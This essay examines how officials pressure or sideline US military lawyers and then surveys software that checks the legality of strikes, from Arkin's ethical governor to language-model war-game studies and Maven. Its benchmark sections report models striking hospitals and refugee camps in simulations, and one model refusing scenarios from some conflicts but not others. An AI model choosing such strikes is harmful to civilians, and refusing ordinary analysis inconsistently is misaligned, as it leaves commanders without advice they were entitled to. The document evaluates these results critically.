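An American judge advocate's career depends on people who may want a particular answer from him. The commander he advises influences his promotion, and the secretary of defense can reassign him or dismiss his most senior colleagues. Lawyers at the Justice Department can overrule his reading of the law. Congress has banned interference with his advice, but the ban does not clearly cover most of the ways officials have controlled military lawyers since 2001.

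### The ban on interference

Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, bans interference with military lawyers' independent legal advice. Under the Army's version, published on GovInfo, "No officer or employee of the Department of Defense may interfere" with the Judge Advocate General's ability to give such advice to the secretary of the Army and the Army's chief of staff. A second clause protects judge advocates in military units when they advise commanders. A captain advising a brigade commander therefore has the same protection as the Army's top lawyer.

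Baker and colleagues leave out the second clause when they discuss the independence of ordinary judge advocates, quoting only the part about the Navy's top lawyer. West (2026), in *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers*, a paper for the campaign group Protect Democracy, quotes both clauses of the Navy's version. Parallel provisions cover the Air Force, the Marine Corps and the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer.

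The ban applies only to people in the Defense Department, so it does not bind the president, the White House staff or the Justice Department. The Army provision does not define "interfere" or set a penalty. It also does not require a commander to consult his lawyer, so leaving the lawyer out of a meeting may not count as interference.

| Lawyer | Whom the lawyer advises | Pressure the ban does not clearly prevent |
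|---|---|---|
| Judge Advocate General | The service's civilian secretary and military chief | Dismissal |
| Legal counsel to the chairman | The chairman and the Joint Chiefs of Staff | A contrary opinion from the Justice Department |
| Judge advocate with a unit | The unit's commander | A poor performance rating from that commander |

In 2025 two senior nominees promised the Senate that they would respect the lawyers' independence. General Dan Caine, the nominee for chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, promised to protect military lawyers from "inappropriate influence and reprisal". His promise is wider than the ban because it covers punishment after the advice as well as pressure beforehand. Earl Matthews, the nominee for general counsel (the Defense Department's top civilian lawyer), acknowledged that nobody in the department may interfere with the senior uniformed lawyers. These promises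 are evidence of what both men understood the law to require, but a lawyer cannot enforce them.

Professional rules also support independence. The Army's code of conduct requires judge advocates to give competent and candid advice. They must also follow the rules of the state that licensed them, although the Army's code prevails in their official work if the two conflict. A judge advocate with an ethical problem is supposed to take it to a more senior lawyer in the technical chain, though some commanders would regard this as going behind their backs.

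### Ratings and promotion

Army performance ratings, however, give commanders influence over their legal advisers' careers. Captain Zach Cohen explains in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that two people rate a judge advocate who advises on operations. The staff judge advocate assesses the adviser's performance, and the unit commander, as "senior rater", assesses the adviser's potential. Promotion boards give more weight to the commander's assessment. Cohen writes that the Army will force out an officer who has neither one "Most Qualified" mark from a senior rater nor several marks of "Highly Qualified", the next grade down.

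The staff judge advocate is no better protected, because a senior commander normally gives him both of his ratings. A captain who refuses a strike may therefore depend on the support of a colonel who also needs a good report from a commander.

Cohen illustrates the pressure with a fictional case, based loosely on Liddick's experience and his own. A lawyer four months into a deployment is woken and called to the operations centre. A drone is filming a man whom more than a hundred people have worked to find. The commander asks, "Can I kill him?" The lawyer thinks the man is too close to a building, but he could justify saying yes with a little creativity. He knows the commander will remember the answer when writing the lawyer's evaluation.

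The pressure is weaker in the roadside case because the lawyer belongs to the brigade's staff, so the battalion commander who wants to fire at the diggers does not evaluate his performance. A superior's lawyer is therefore less exposed to pressure from that commander, as well as more experienced, although the brigade commander may also want the strike.

Cohen's evidence is mostly Army regulations and anecdotes, including a 2015 critique by an Army major of how the service rates officers in general. He wrote the article as a law student, after serving as an engineer officer with an Army Ranger battalion. He shows that commanders can reward compliant lawyers but not how often they do. The frequency would be hard to establish, because a commander who dislikes a refusal can give the lawyer a lower rating without explaining why. Writing that the lawyer had blocked too many strikes would create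 evidence of interference.

Cohen would remove commanders from these ratings, as the Army already does for military judges. This would deal with the conflict directly, but commanders know things a distant legal office does not, such as whether the lawyer answers the pager and understands the weapons. A rating system run only by lawyers might also reward excessive caution. The Army could keep the commander's written comments while letting a senior lawyer give the decisive rating.

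### Exclusion: the interrogation dispute

Officials can avoid a lawyer's objection by making the decision without him. The best-known American example concerns prisoners rather than targets. In early 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that the Geneva Conventions did not cover al-Qaeda and Taliban prisoners captured in Afghanistan. Attorney General John Ashcroft supported this reading in a letter to President George W. Bush, partly because it reduced the risk of prosecutions.

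Judge advocates complained about the interrogation methods that followed. In response, Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, set up a working group on the subject in January 2003. The Air Force's deputy Judge Advocate General was among the first military lawyers to put objections in writing, in what one account calls "vehemently argued memos". The group's April report still did not condemn the methods. Its drafters admitted that their conclusions might reduce support for the war on terrorism.

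West attributes part of the failure to rank. The Judge Advocates General were then two-star officers, and some meetings were open only to officers with three or four stars. A defense official later recalled that in other meetings a two-star officer sat against the wall, "not at the table." Senator Lindsey Graham, a former Air Force lawyer, said the military lawyers had warned that the policy would cause problems for commanders and troops, and he called them "prophetic".

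Congress passed the bans on interference in 2004 and raised the top lawyers to three-star rank in 2008. It removed the three-star requirement in its defence law for 2017, but officers in these posts kept the rank until 2025. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the minimum protections in Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. The ruling supported the military lawyers on a central point, more than three years after they had objected.

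Higher rank would have helped them hear about the policy earlier and object in person. It would probably not have changed the result, because their main problem in 2003 was a contrary opinion from the Justice Department, which a three-star officer could not have overruled either.

### Dismissal: the top lawyers in 2025

In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, dismissed the Judge Advocates General of the Army and the Air Force, saying they had been "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". According to West, the Navy's top lawyer had retired early and an acting successor held the post. But a ProPublica report, *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026), counts the Navy's top lawyer among those Hegseth fired.

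The replacements at the Army and the Air Force were two-star lawyers from the National Guard, the part-time force shared by the states and the federal government. A two-star Marine general became the Navy's top lawyer in August 2025. All three posts were then back at two-star rank, which their holders also had in 2003, when they struggled to get into meetings.

The administration can reasonably argue that an elected president must be able to replace senior officers who obstruct lawful orders. If these lawyers had delayed operations over policy while presenting their objections as law, the president would have had good grounds to remove them. But in explaining the removals, Hegseth identified no mistaken legal opinion and no order that they wrongly held up, and his complaint about roadblocks would also apply to a lawyer who correctly called an order unlawful.

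The dismissals did not directly change who sat in any targeting cell, but the Judge Advocates General influence the lawyers there indirectly, as heads of the independent hierarchy that Dickinson considered important. A captain who sees the top lawyer dismissed may doubt that senior colleagues will protect him.

West predicts that judge advocates will suppress their objections as a result. This is plausible, but he does not count instances of withheld advice, which would be very hard to do. If objections fell after February 2025, an outsider could not easily tell whether lawyers were afraid to object or commanders had stopped asking for advice.

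Congress responded in its defence law for 2026, which requires the defence secretary to notify it of a Judge Advocate General's removal, and give a reason, within five days after the removal takes effect. By May 2026, the new subsection appeared in the Army provision on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal law. The requirement may discourage a dismissal that would be embarrassing to explain, but Congress receives the explanation too late to prevent the dismissal. West wants Congress to go further by allowing removal only for good cause and giving the Judge Advocates General sole authority over their subordinates' careers. That would protect captains from political pressure but would make their careers depend heavily on one officer.

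### Binding opinions: the boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people whom the administration described as drug traffickers. It was the first in a series of such strikes. The administration relied on a classified opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which reportedly concluded that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels.

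The conclusion that an armed conflict exists matters more than any later check on a particular boat. In an armed conflict, forces may attack enemy fighters because of their status. Outside an armed conflict, they may generally kill a suspected smuggler only to stop an imminent threat to life. A lawyer who rejects the claim of armed conflict would therefore object to every strike in the campaign, even if the people on board had been identified with certainty.

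NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior judge advocate at Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the region, had raised this kind of objection before the strikes began. He reportedly feared that they could amount to extrajudicial killings, and more senior officials, including some at the Justice Department, overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised such concerns. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing his written advice.

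If the report is right, the ban on interference would have done little to help him. Executive-branch lawyers by long practice treat opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel, which is outside the Defense Department, as binding. Such an opinion can leave a judge advocate free to state his view while giving his commander a more authoritative one to follow. It works much like a ruling by Israel's Military Advocate General, except that civilians write it and a single opinion can cover a whole campaign before anyone has identified individual targets.

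Such an opinion still leaves legal questions about each attack, as the second strike of 2 September shows. The first strike left two survivors in the boat's wreckage. Admiral Frank Bradley, who then headed the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered the second, which killed them. The law of armed conflict protects shipwrecked people who do not continue to fight, and the Defense Department's manual uses an order to fire on them as an example of a clearly illegal order. The White House defended the strike as lawful and said its purpose was to destroy the boat.

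According to the Associated Press, Bradley consulted a military lawyer before the second strike. The consultation alone does not show that the strike was lawful, or that the lawyer thought so, because the lawyer might have objected, cleared the strike, or answered a narrower question about the wreck and its cargo. The advice would also have depended on whether the staff described the men as helpless survivors or as a crew that could still recover the drugs.

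To get some of the evidence, Congress withheld a substantial part of Hegseth's travel budget in the 2026 defence law until lawmakers received unedited videos of the strikes. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he was due to provide the video of the bombing to the armed services committees on 17 December. The footage could help the committees judge whether the two men were shipwrecked, but they would also need the written opinions and a record of what the staff told the lawyers to assess the lawyers' role.

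### Diversion: judges and prosecutors

Officials can also weaken legal advice by giving military lawyers other work. In August 2025 Hegseth authorised up to 600 judge advocates to serve as temporary immigration judges for renewable six-month terms. The Justice Department had dropped its usual requirement of immigration or judicial experience, so it could appoint any attorney.

The figure of 600 was a ceiling, and the number who actually served may have been only in the dozens, as Novelly reported. The difference is important when estimating the cost. If 600 active-duty lawyers each served one six-month term, the armed forces would lose 300 lawyer-years of work:

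**600 lawyers × 0.5 years = 300 lawyer-years**

That is 6 per cent of a year's work from about 5,000 lawyers. If 60 lawyers went instead, the loss would be 0.6 per cent. Even a small loss could matter if the lawyers came from the teams that advise on operations, but the published figures do not include the lawyers' previous jobs.

From January 2026 the Pentagon also lent more judge advocates to federal prosecutors' offices. Twenty went to Memphis, and others worked in Minnesota and Washington. Military lawyers had long prosecuted civilians for offences on military bases, but according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's report, quoted by Ioanes, they now took cases "with no direct connection to the military".

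In February 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota held one of the military lawyers in civil contempt over the government's repeated failures to obey court orders. He admitted that the case had slipped "through the cracks". He had never practised in federal court and had received nearly 130 cases in a month. His experience points to risks from workload and training, but it does not establish how the other military lawyers performed.

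West argues that both kinds of assignment break the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars the military from enforcing civilian law unless Congress or the Constitution expressly permits it. His argument about the prosecutors relies on the history of the laws that allow such loans and on the services' own regulations, which require a connection to the military. The argument from the regulations is strong, but the paper cites no court ruling against the assignments.

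Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force major general and judge advocate, told Ioanes that the lawyers had probably looked like a convenient resource because they "couldn't quit". None of these accounts shows that the administration chose lawyers who had objected to strikes. The transfers still give officials control, because an official who can send a lawyer away for six months also decides how many remain to advise commanders.

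### The reviews of 2026

On 11 March 2026 Hegseth ordered the services to review their legal work. His memo, *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), came from the Department of War, the administration's additional name for the Defense Department. He argued that uniformed and civilian lawyers duplicated each other's work and that their responsibilities and reporting lines were unclear. He also argued that too few judge advocates were left to support combat because others were doing jobs civilians could do.

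The memo recommends that the Judge Advocates General handle military justice and operational law, including the law of armed conflict, and that the general counsels, who are civilian lawyers, handle subjects such as property, commercial contracts and patents. Each side would issue the deciding opinions in its own field after coordinating with the other. The services may depart from this division if their secretaries find a good reason.

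On paper, this strengthens military lawyers in the area that matters most for targeting. All recommendations must also preserve the "statutory roles, functions, and independence" of the top uniformed lawyers. An Army commander with a hard question about a strike could take it to a chain of uniformed lawyers with clear authority to answer it. The Justice Department could still issue a contrary opinion, and the secretary could still dismiss the officer at the top of the chain.

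In the memo, Hegseth also directed that rating chains reflect the control of the Judge Advocates General or the general counsels over "all aspects" of their lawyers' legal work. Depending on how the Army carries this out, it could reduce a commander's influence over his lawyer, as Cohen wants. But the memo does not expressly remove commanders as senior raters. The change would also give more influence to senior lawyers whom the secretary can replace, so a lawyer could face less pressure from his commander but more from officials in Washington.

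Hegseth also made it possible for a Judge Advocate General to regain a third star if the service's secretary recommends it. This partly answers the critics' complaint about rank. But a lawyer whose star depends on a political appointee's recommendation, rather than being guaranteed by law, may feel that he has to earn it.

In the video that accompanied the order, Hegseth called for a "ruthless, no-excuses review" and a "hard reset", according to the Pentagon news service's *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (Olay, 2026). Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026) reported that he wanted to judge legal offices by whether they made the military more lethal. That standard fits poorly with part of the job, because a lawyer who stops an unlawful strike has done good work without making the military more lethal.

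Sean Timmons, one of the experts Federal News Network quoted, thought the real aim was "to thin out the ranks considerably" and push experienced lawyers into retirement. The memo sets no target for cuts and reports a shortage of judge advocates for combat work, which is evidence against his reading. However, Hegseth gave no figures for duplicated posts or for commanders who lacked advice, so readers cannot check how serious the problem was. West also finds the policy contradictory because the memo assigns federal litigation and coordination with the Justice Department to civilian lawyers, while the administration was using military lawyers as federal prosecutors.

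The services had 45 days, until 25 April, to report. Just Security later noted that the deadline had passed without any published results. Before the results appeared, Hegseth announced a second, broader review. Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026) describes a new panel with no fixed end date. Hegseth created the panel in a memo of 8 May and presented it in a video three days later.

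Matthews, the general counsel who had acknowledged the ban on interference, oversees the panel. It reports to Hegseth and covers training, organisation and advice to commanders as well as military justice. Hegseth had disbanded an earlier body, the Military Justice Review Panel, the year before. According to Military Times, that panel had 13 independent experts who reported to Congress, and it completed a 238-page review of military criminal law at the end of 2024.

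Some military lawyers agree that the system needs reform. Ira Rushing, a judge advocate in the Mississippi National Guard, told Military Times that discharge review boards took about a year and boards correcting military records took nearly two. He also thought defence lawyers lacked resources. These are good reasons for a review, but they are not evidence that lawyers are delaying strikes.

Lepper believes Hegseth wants to weaken legal limits on operations. He told Military Times that the secretary had offered "no evidence" that lawyers were getting in the way of quick decisions on the battlefield. Individual examples exist, such as the night Mullah Omar escaped, but to support a general claim the Pentagon would need to publish how often legal review delayed lawful attacks and for how long.

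Eugene Fidell, who teaches military justice at Yale, pointed out that the Pentagon can strongly influence what Congress enacts. The panel's proposals could therefore outlast Hegseth. On 4 November, when the panel had existed for about six months, the Pentagon still called the review "forthcoming" in an article's headline (Semblen, *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System*, 2026).

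### An early retirement and an unfinished bill

Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced his retirement in July 2026, nearly a year before the end of his term. He told ProPublica that he was leaving "for personal reasons". The job had kept him apart from his wife for two years, and he wanted to put his family first.

Rutledge places Widmar's departure in a series that includes that of Admiral Alvin Holsey, who left Southern Command in late 2025 with two years of his term remaining. Congress can legitimately investigate the series, but it does not show that Widmar's explanation is false. A former senior judge advocate who called Widmar well regarded and trusted gave no evidence that anyone had forced him out. Whatever Widmar's reasons for leaving, Hegseth and Caine would have a say in choosing the chairman's next legal adviser.

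Congress was also considering the transfers of military lawyers in its defence bill for 2027. In June, House Republicans removed a provision that would have limited the use of military lawyers in civilian roles. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version includes a milder provision from Senator Elizabeth Warren. It would order the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to examine the transfers and their effect on readiness and morale.

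The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A motion to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed despite a 50 to 46 vote, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors government. On 18 September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a joint text, so they could still drop Warren's provision. If it survives, the investigators will be able to establish how many lawyers left their military posts and which commanders lost them, but the provision would not return any of those lawyers to their posts.

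## Software that checks the legality of strikes

An automated legality check is software that judges whether a proposed official act is lawful and then warns, reports or refuses. In targeting, it could do some of the work for which armed forces have too few lawyers, and unlike a lawyer, it has no career that a commander could threaten. It can check in a fraction of a second whether a building is on the no-strike list, but it has no agreed method for deciding whether six deaths are excessive, because people have not agreed on one.

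### Rules and judgement

Software can check a legal requirement that depends only on recorded facts. In the simplest case, it compares the coordinates of the aim point with those on the no-strike list and blocks the strike if they match, unless the right officer has removed the building from the list. It can check approval levels by comparing the casualty estimate with the commander's threshold, and weapon restrictions by comparing the proposed bomb and fuse with the orders in force. It could also reject any target whose latest image is more than 90 days old, the normal limit in the 2015 American instruction.

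| Question in the lawyer's review | What software could do | What a person would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target on the no-strike list? | Compare its coordinates with the list | Whether a listed building has lost its protection |
| Who may approve the strike? | Compare the casualty estimate with the threshold | Whether the estimate left anyone out |
| Do the orders allow this weapon here? | Compare the weapon and fuse with the orders | Whether an unclear order covers this case |
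| Is this person a fighter or a civilian? | Give a probability based on images and intercepts | How much certainty is enough |
| Could the attack harm fewer civilians? | Try other weapons, aim points and hours | Whether a delay or a smaller bomb is practicable |
| Is the harm excessive? | Add up the expected deaths | How many deaths the advantage can justify |

In the roadside case, software could confirm that the road is not on the list and that the battalion commander's orders let him approve artillery fire. It could not determine whether the diggers are burying a bomb or clearing a ditch, and whether the strike is legal depends on that.

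Image-recognition software can attach a probability to such a guess, but someone has to choose how high it must be before an attack may go ahead. If a force attacks 1,000 people, each of whom an accurate system has rated 90 per cent likely to be a fighter, about 100 of them will be civilians. The law sets no percentage, so a programmer who sets the threshold at 90 per cent is deciding a question that governments have left open.

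### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues built an early check of this kind with US Army funding and described it in 2009. Their "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, was a component for armed robots. It sat between the software that proposed an attack and the weapon's controls.

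The governor stored each constraint as a record. The record stated whether the constraint prohibited or required force, where it came from, whether it was switched on and what conditions triggered it. The laws of war went into a long-term store that nobody could change without special two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission went into a short-term one. One prohibition looked roughly like this:

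**Target identified AND target close to a cultural landmark → do not attack**

Before any weapon release, the governor went through four steps:

1. It turned sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
2. It compared these statements with every active prohibition. A single match blocked the attack.
3. It checked whether any order required an attack on this kind of target. If none did, it blocked the attack.
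4. It tried different weapons and release positions, discarded those that broke a prohibition, and kept the one with the least expected harm. If that harm was still too high for the target's importance, it tried a less powerful weapon, and it blocked the attack if no weapon was left.

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy fighters were attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because its rules classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a full apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a position from which the drone could drop a 500-pound bomb without damaging either building, though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

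The cemetery rule was simple to program but stricter than the law. The law protects cultural property from attack, but fighters near it are still lawful targets if the attacker takes precautions and the expected harm is not excessive. An army can choose to be stricter, as rules of engagement often are, but its officers should know that the program is applying a policy rather than the law.

The search in the fourth step is more useful. Lawyers ask whether another bomb or aim point would achieve the same result with less harm. The search does much the same, and a computer can try far more combinations than a tired planner. In the hypothetical strike on the command post, the search would have found the night attack only if it had also tried different hours.

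Proportionality was the weakest part of the governor. It used a table that matched five levels of military necessity with four levels of collateral damage. A target at level 2 justified "low" damage, for example, and one at level 5 justified "high" damage. Arkin's team called these values purely hypothetical. The table had no category above "high", so it could not have ruled out any attack on a level 5 target as excessive. To make a table for real use, someone would have to decide how much collateral damage each level of necessity justifies, a question on which academics and officers disagreed widely.

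The design also assumed that the robot could identify its target accurately and measure its own uncertainty. Arkin's team called this a major assumption and believed engineers would eventually make it true. If the robot misidentified a building, the governor could permit an unlawful strike even though its rules were correct. At Kunduz, a rule against attacking hospitals would not have prevented the strike if the software, like the crew, had identified the hospital as a Taliban position. Simply comparing the building's coordinates with the no-strike list would have caught the mistake, but the crew did not have the list.

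### Predicting facts and leaving the law to lawyers

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks it is very difficult to translate abstract legal concepts directly into code. Apart from tax software, she finds few examples of software that reaches reliable legal conclusions. She proposed a more modest use of software in *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (Deeks, 2020) and summarised it in a Lieber Institute article of the same title (2022). Her model for this is the use of algorithms in criminal courts, where an algorithm predicts how dangerous a defendant is and a judge then decides on bail.

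Deeks divides the work into three phases, which she calls law-algorithm-law. Lawyers and programmers first identify the rules that matter for an operation and the facts that bear on them. If the algorithm is meant to predict whether someone is a serious enough security threat to detain, those facts might include hostile acts, age, past detentions, tribal relationships and communications. Programmers then train the algorithm on past cases. Finally, the algorithm produces a prediction with a confidence level, and a military lawyer decides whether the person meets the legal test and advises the commander.

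This division assigns the legal judgement as the law already does. Deeks also expects other benefits. Officials would have to agree in advance on which law applies and which facts count, and people outside the Defense Department could take part because the work would happen before deployment. Armed forces could reconstruct their decisions more easily afterwards. Officers who saw the factors written down might also have to explain more clearly the reasons for decisions they make without a computer.

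Deeks acknowledges that the algorithm needs a lot of high-quality training data, but targeting produces little of it because armed forces often do not establish whom they killed. If the records list a dead farmer as a fighter, the algorithm will learn to classify similar farmers as fighters. She also suggests showing users only high-confidence predictions. That would remove many weak predictions from the system's output, but lawyers would get little practice in questioning it.

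### Language models in simulated wars

Arkin and Deeks wrote before armed forces could ask a general-purpose language model about a strike in ordinary English. Researchers have since tested how such models behave in war games, though mostly as planners. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts, 30 for each of three models. Each conflict began with the same air crisis, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. A single model played all six fictional countries in a conflict for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy, cyber operations, and strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets.

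Drinkall measured the average numbers of civilian and dual-use targets struck per simulation. He also measured the average expected civilian casualties per strike on those targets, and the average expected civilian casualties from the most harmful strike in each simulation. He took the casualty figures from three historical examples of each kind of attack, which gave 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital.

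| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian target struck | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per strike, turns 1 to 4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected casualties per strike, turns 10 to 14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

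The breach rates of 16.7 to 66.7 per cent are the share of whole simulations that contained at least one strike on a civilian object, not the share of strikes that were unlawful. Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 actions, so LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes were about 1.4 per cent of its choices. That is still alarming when the targets include a refugee camp and a hospital. The rise in expected harm over time is also worrying, because a real campaign lasts much longer than 14 turns.

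Drinkall notes that half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that no human players faced the same choices. The three models are also old by now. Most importantly for a legality check, nobody asked them to review anything. The experiment cannot show whether a model that orders a strike on a hospital while playing a country at war would correctly call the same strike unlawful if a commander asked it for legal advice.

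*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in January and February 2026. Its 136 scenarios were based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and included legal problems such as human shields, heritage sites and military positions beside protected buildings. Each model had to recommend a course of action, and the compliance score is the share of legal constraints that its recommendations respected. A second score measures how many of the applicable constraints the model named before recommending anything, which is closer to a lawyer's work.

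| Model | Scenarios refused | Constraints named | Constraints respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. The large commercial models mostly made subtle mistakes about proportionality, while the smallest often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are legally protected. Models that named more constraints also broke fewer. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to notice a rule. That is plausible, though more capable models would probably name more constraints and break fewer anyway.

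How often a model refused was a poor indicator of its legal skill. GPT-5.4 Pro declined 25 of the 136 scenarios but complied with the law less often than Claude Opus 4.6, which declined 11. The commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union. Commanders have to decide in either case, so a human adviser who discussed one war but not the other would be little use to them.

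The small models matter because they can run on a laptop. In the large war Major Smith envisages, radio signals give away a command post's position, so a forward unit might have no connection to a larger model. Li and colleagues ran three small models on a gaming laptop, and each answer took about half a minute. Compression made the models faster but cut the compliance of Llama-3.2-3B from 31 to 7.5 per cent. In these tests, the models best suited to working offline were the least fit to give legal advice. Small models may have improved since, as the large ones have.

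The scoring has two weaknesses. Three military law experts wrote checklists, and three language models used them to mark the answers by majority vote. All three were also among the nine models being tested, so each helped mark its own answers. The checklists also had to turn proportionality into items that a marker could tick. This makes the scores repeatable, but a model could lose marks for an answer that some competent lawyers would accept and others would reject.

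A 2025 experiment by Mavi and colleagues, which Drinkall describes, came closer to testing a legality check. It gave models plainly unlawful targeting orders and measured how often they refused. Recognising such an order is the easy part of a legal adviser's job. A fuller test would give models target files, some with an old image or a missing fact, and ask them to advise the commander. Military lawyers would do the same task with the same files and time limits.

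In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) propose testing the model, screen, operator and command structure together, at the speed of a real operation. Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht. They point out that the safety tests AI companies run before selling a model do not cover the law of armed conflict.

### What armed forces have fielded

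Software that proposes targets is already in wide use. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built largely by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. According to the Washington think tank CSIS's guide *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone images. A user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result in the same system. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

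Maven also includes language models, which answer questions about documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. Anthropic's Claude powered these tools until at least the spring of 2026. By then, after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace it within six months. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

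Newswav's *Artificial intelligence has brought a new way of war* summarises Israeli reporting that Israel's Gospel system identifies buildings militants are likely to be using, while its Lavender system identifies individuals. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* reports that, before the Iran war, Israeli planners showed their American colleagues a "target bank" of thousands of Iranian targets with the munitions needed for each. In both Israeli and American forces, a person approves each target, except in extreme cases such as defence against a mass of incoming missiles.

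Defense One (2026) lists six steps in this process, and the American lawyer still comes fourth, after the staff have built the target database and matched weapons to targets. Maven speeds up the earlier steps. A former NATO general told The Economist that a task that once took dozens of people tens of hours now takes two minutes. If legal review still takes half an hour, it becomes the slowest step, and staff who want to go faster will press the lawyer to shorten it.

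Lawyers could have cleared planned targets weeks in advance, so the figure of 1,000 strikes in a day doesn't mean that they reviewed 1,000 files that day. Early review gives them more time, but the facts may change before the attack. A former American commander told The Economist that lawyers explain consequences rather than say "You can't do that". He was right that lawyers have no veto, but a lawyer who thinks a strike is unlawful has a duty to say so.

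There is much less evidence that anyone has fielded software that does the lawyer's own work. In a Guardian report, *AI is actively involved in the war with Iran*, Booth and Milmo (2026) write that Palantir's system "uses automated reasoning to evaluate legal grounds for a strike", but they give no source or example. CSIS researchers, who read unpublished Palantir documents, reproduce a non-exhaustive list of six main capabilities that includes target management and image recognition but no legal review of strikes. The only legal function they describe helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Maven may check targets against no-strike lists and mission rules, which a journalist could fairly call automated reasoning about law, but one unsourced sentence is not enough to establish that it does more.

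The Pentagon has also tried software that supports the lawyer indirectly. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Defense Department report on its centre for protecting civilians, which developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage. In an Army exercise, these tools reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent, but that figure does not measure accuracy. The centre shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025.

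Military lawyers have access to language models, at least for office work. Lieutenant Colonel Jeremy DeLaCerda, a legal adviser at the Air Force command responsible for nuclear missiles and bombers, wrote *Large Language Models* in about mid-2025. He says the models could speed up work on emails, documents, opening statements and closing arguments, but he does not mention advice on strikes.

Most of DeLaCerda's article is about secrecy. Lawyers may put sensitive government information only into approved systems, such as the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT, both then experimental. They must also protect their clients' confidences, and a system open to the whole service might expose a defence lawyer's questions to the prosecutor in the same case. In 2023 the Navy had recommended that nobody use commercial models for operations. DeLaCerda thought that avoiding language models might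 be the most prudent choice in many cases, but that as the models became more capable and common, lawyers would have to consider whether their duty of competence allowed them to go without. He wrote this more than a year ago, and the models have improved a great deal since.

| Software | Status |
|---|---|
| Target selection and weapon matching (Maven, Gospel, Lavender) | In use |
| No-strike databases and computer estimates of civilian harm | In use |
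| Civilian environment layer and AskSage | Developed, with an Army exercise reported |
| Language models for lawyers' drafting | Available by 2025, then experimental |
| Automated assessment of a strike's legality | One unsourced report |
| Predictions that a lawyer then reviews, as Deeks suggests | Proposed |
| Arkin's governor | Simulation only |

### What a legality check could add

The best argument for automated checks is that they could cover strikes no lawyer has time to read. In an invented example, planners propose 1,000 targets in a day, and 20 of the strikes would be unlawful. One lawyer is on duty at all times, which gives 1,440 minutes of review, or 86 seconds per file. Suppose a program reads everything first, flags 90 per cent of the unlawful strikes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the lawful ones:

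**(0.9 × 20) + (0.05 × 980) = 18 + 49 = 67 files**

A lawyer who reads only those files has more than 21 minutes for each. Two unlawful strikes still go ahead without review, but a lawyer who spends only 86 seconds on each of 1,000 files would probably miss more than two.

A program could run the same legal check at any hour and repeat it just before weapons release, when the facts may have changed. A patrol that cannot reach a lawyer could use it too. The program could also record what the staff entered, which rule it applied and what the commander did next. These records would give researchers much of the data they need to judge whether legal advice reduces harm.

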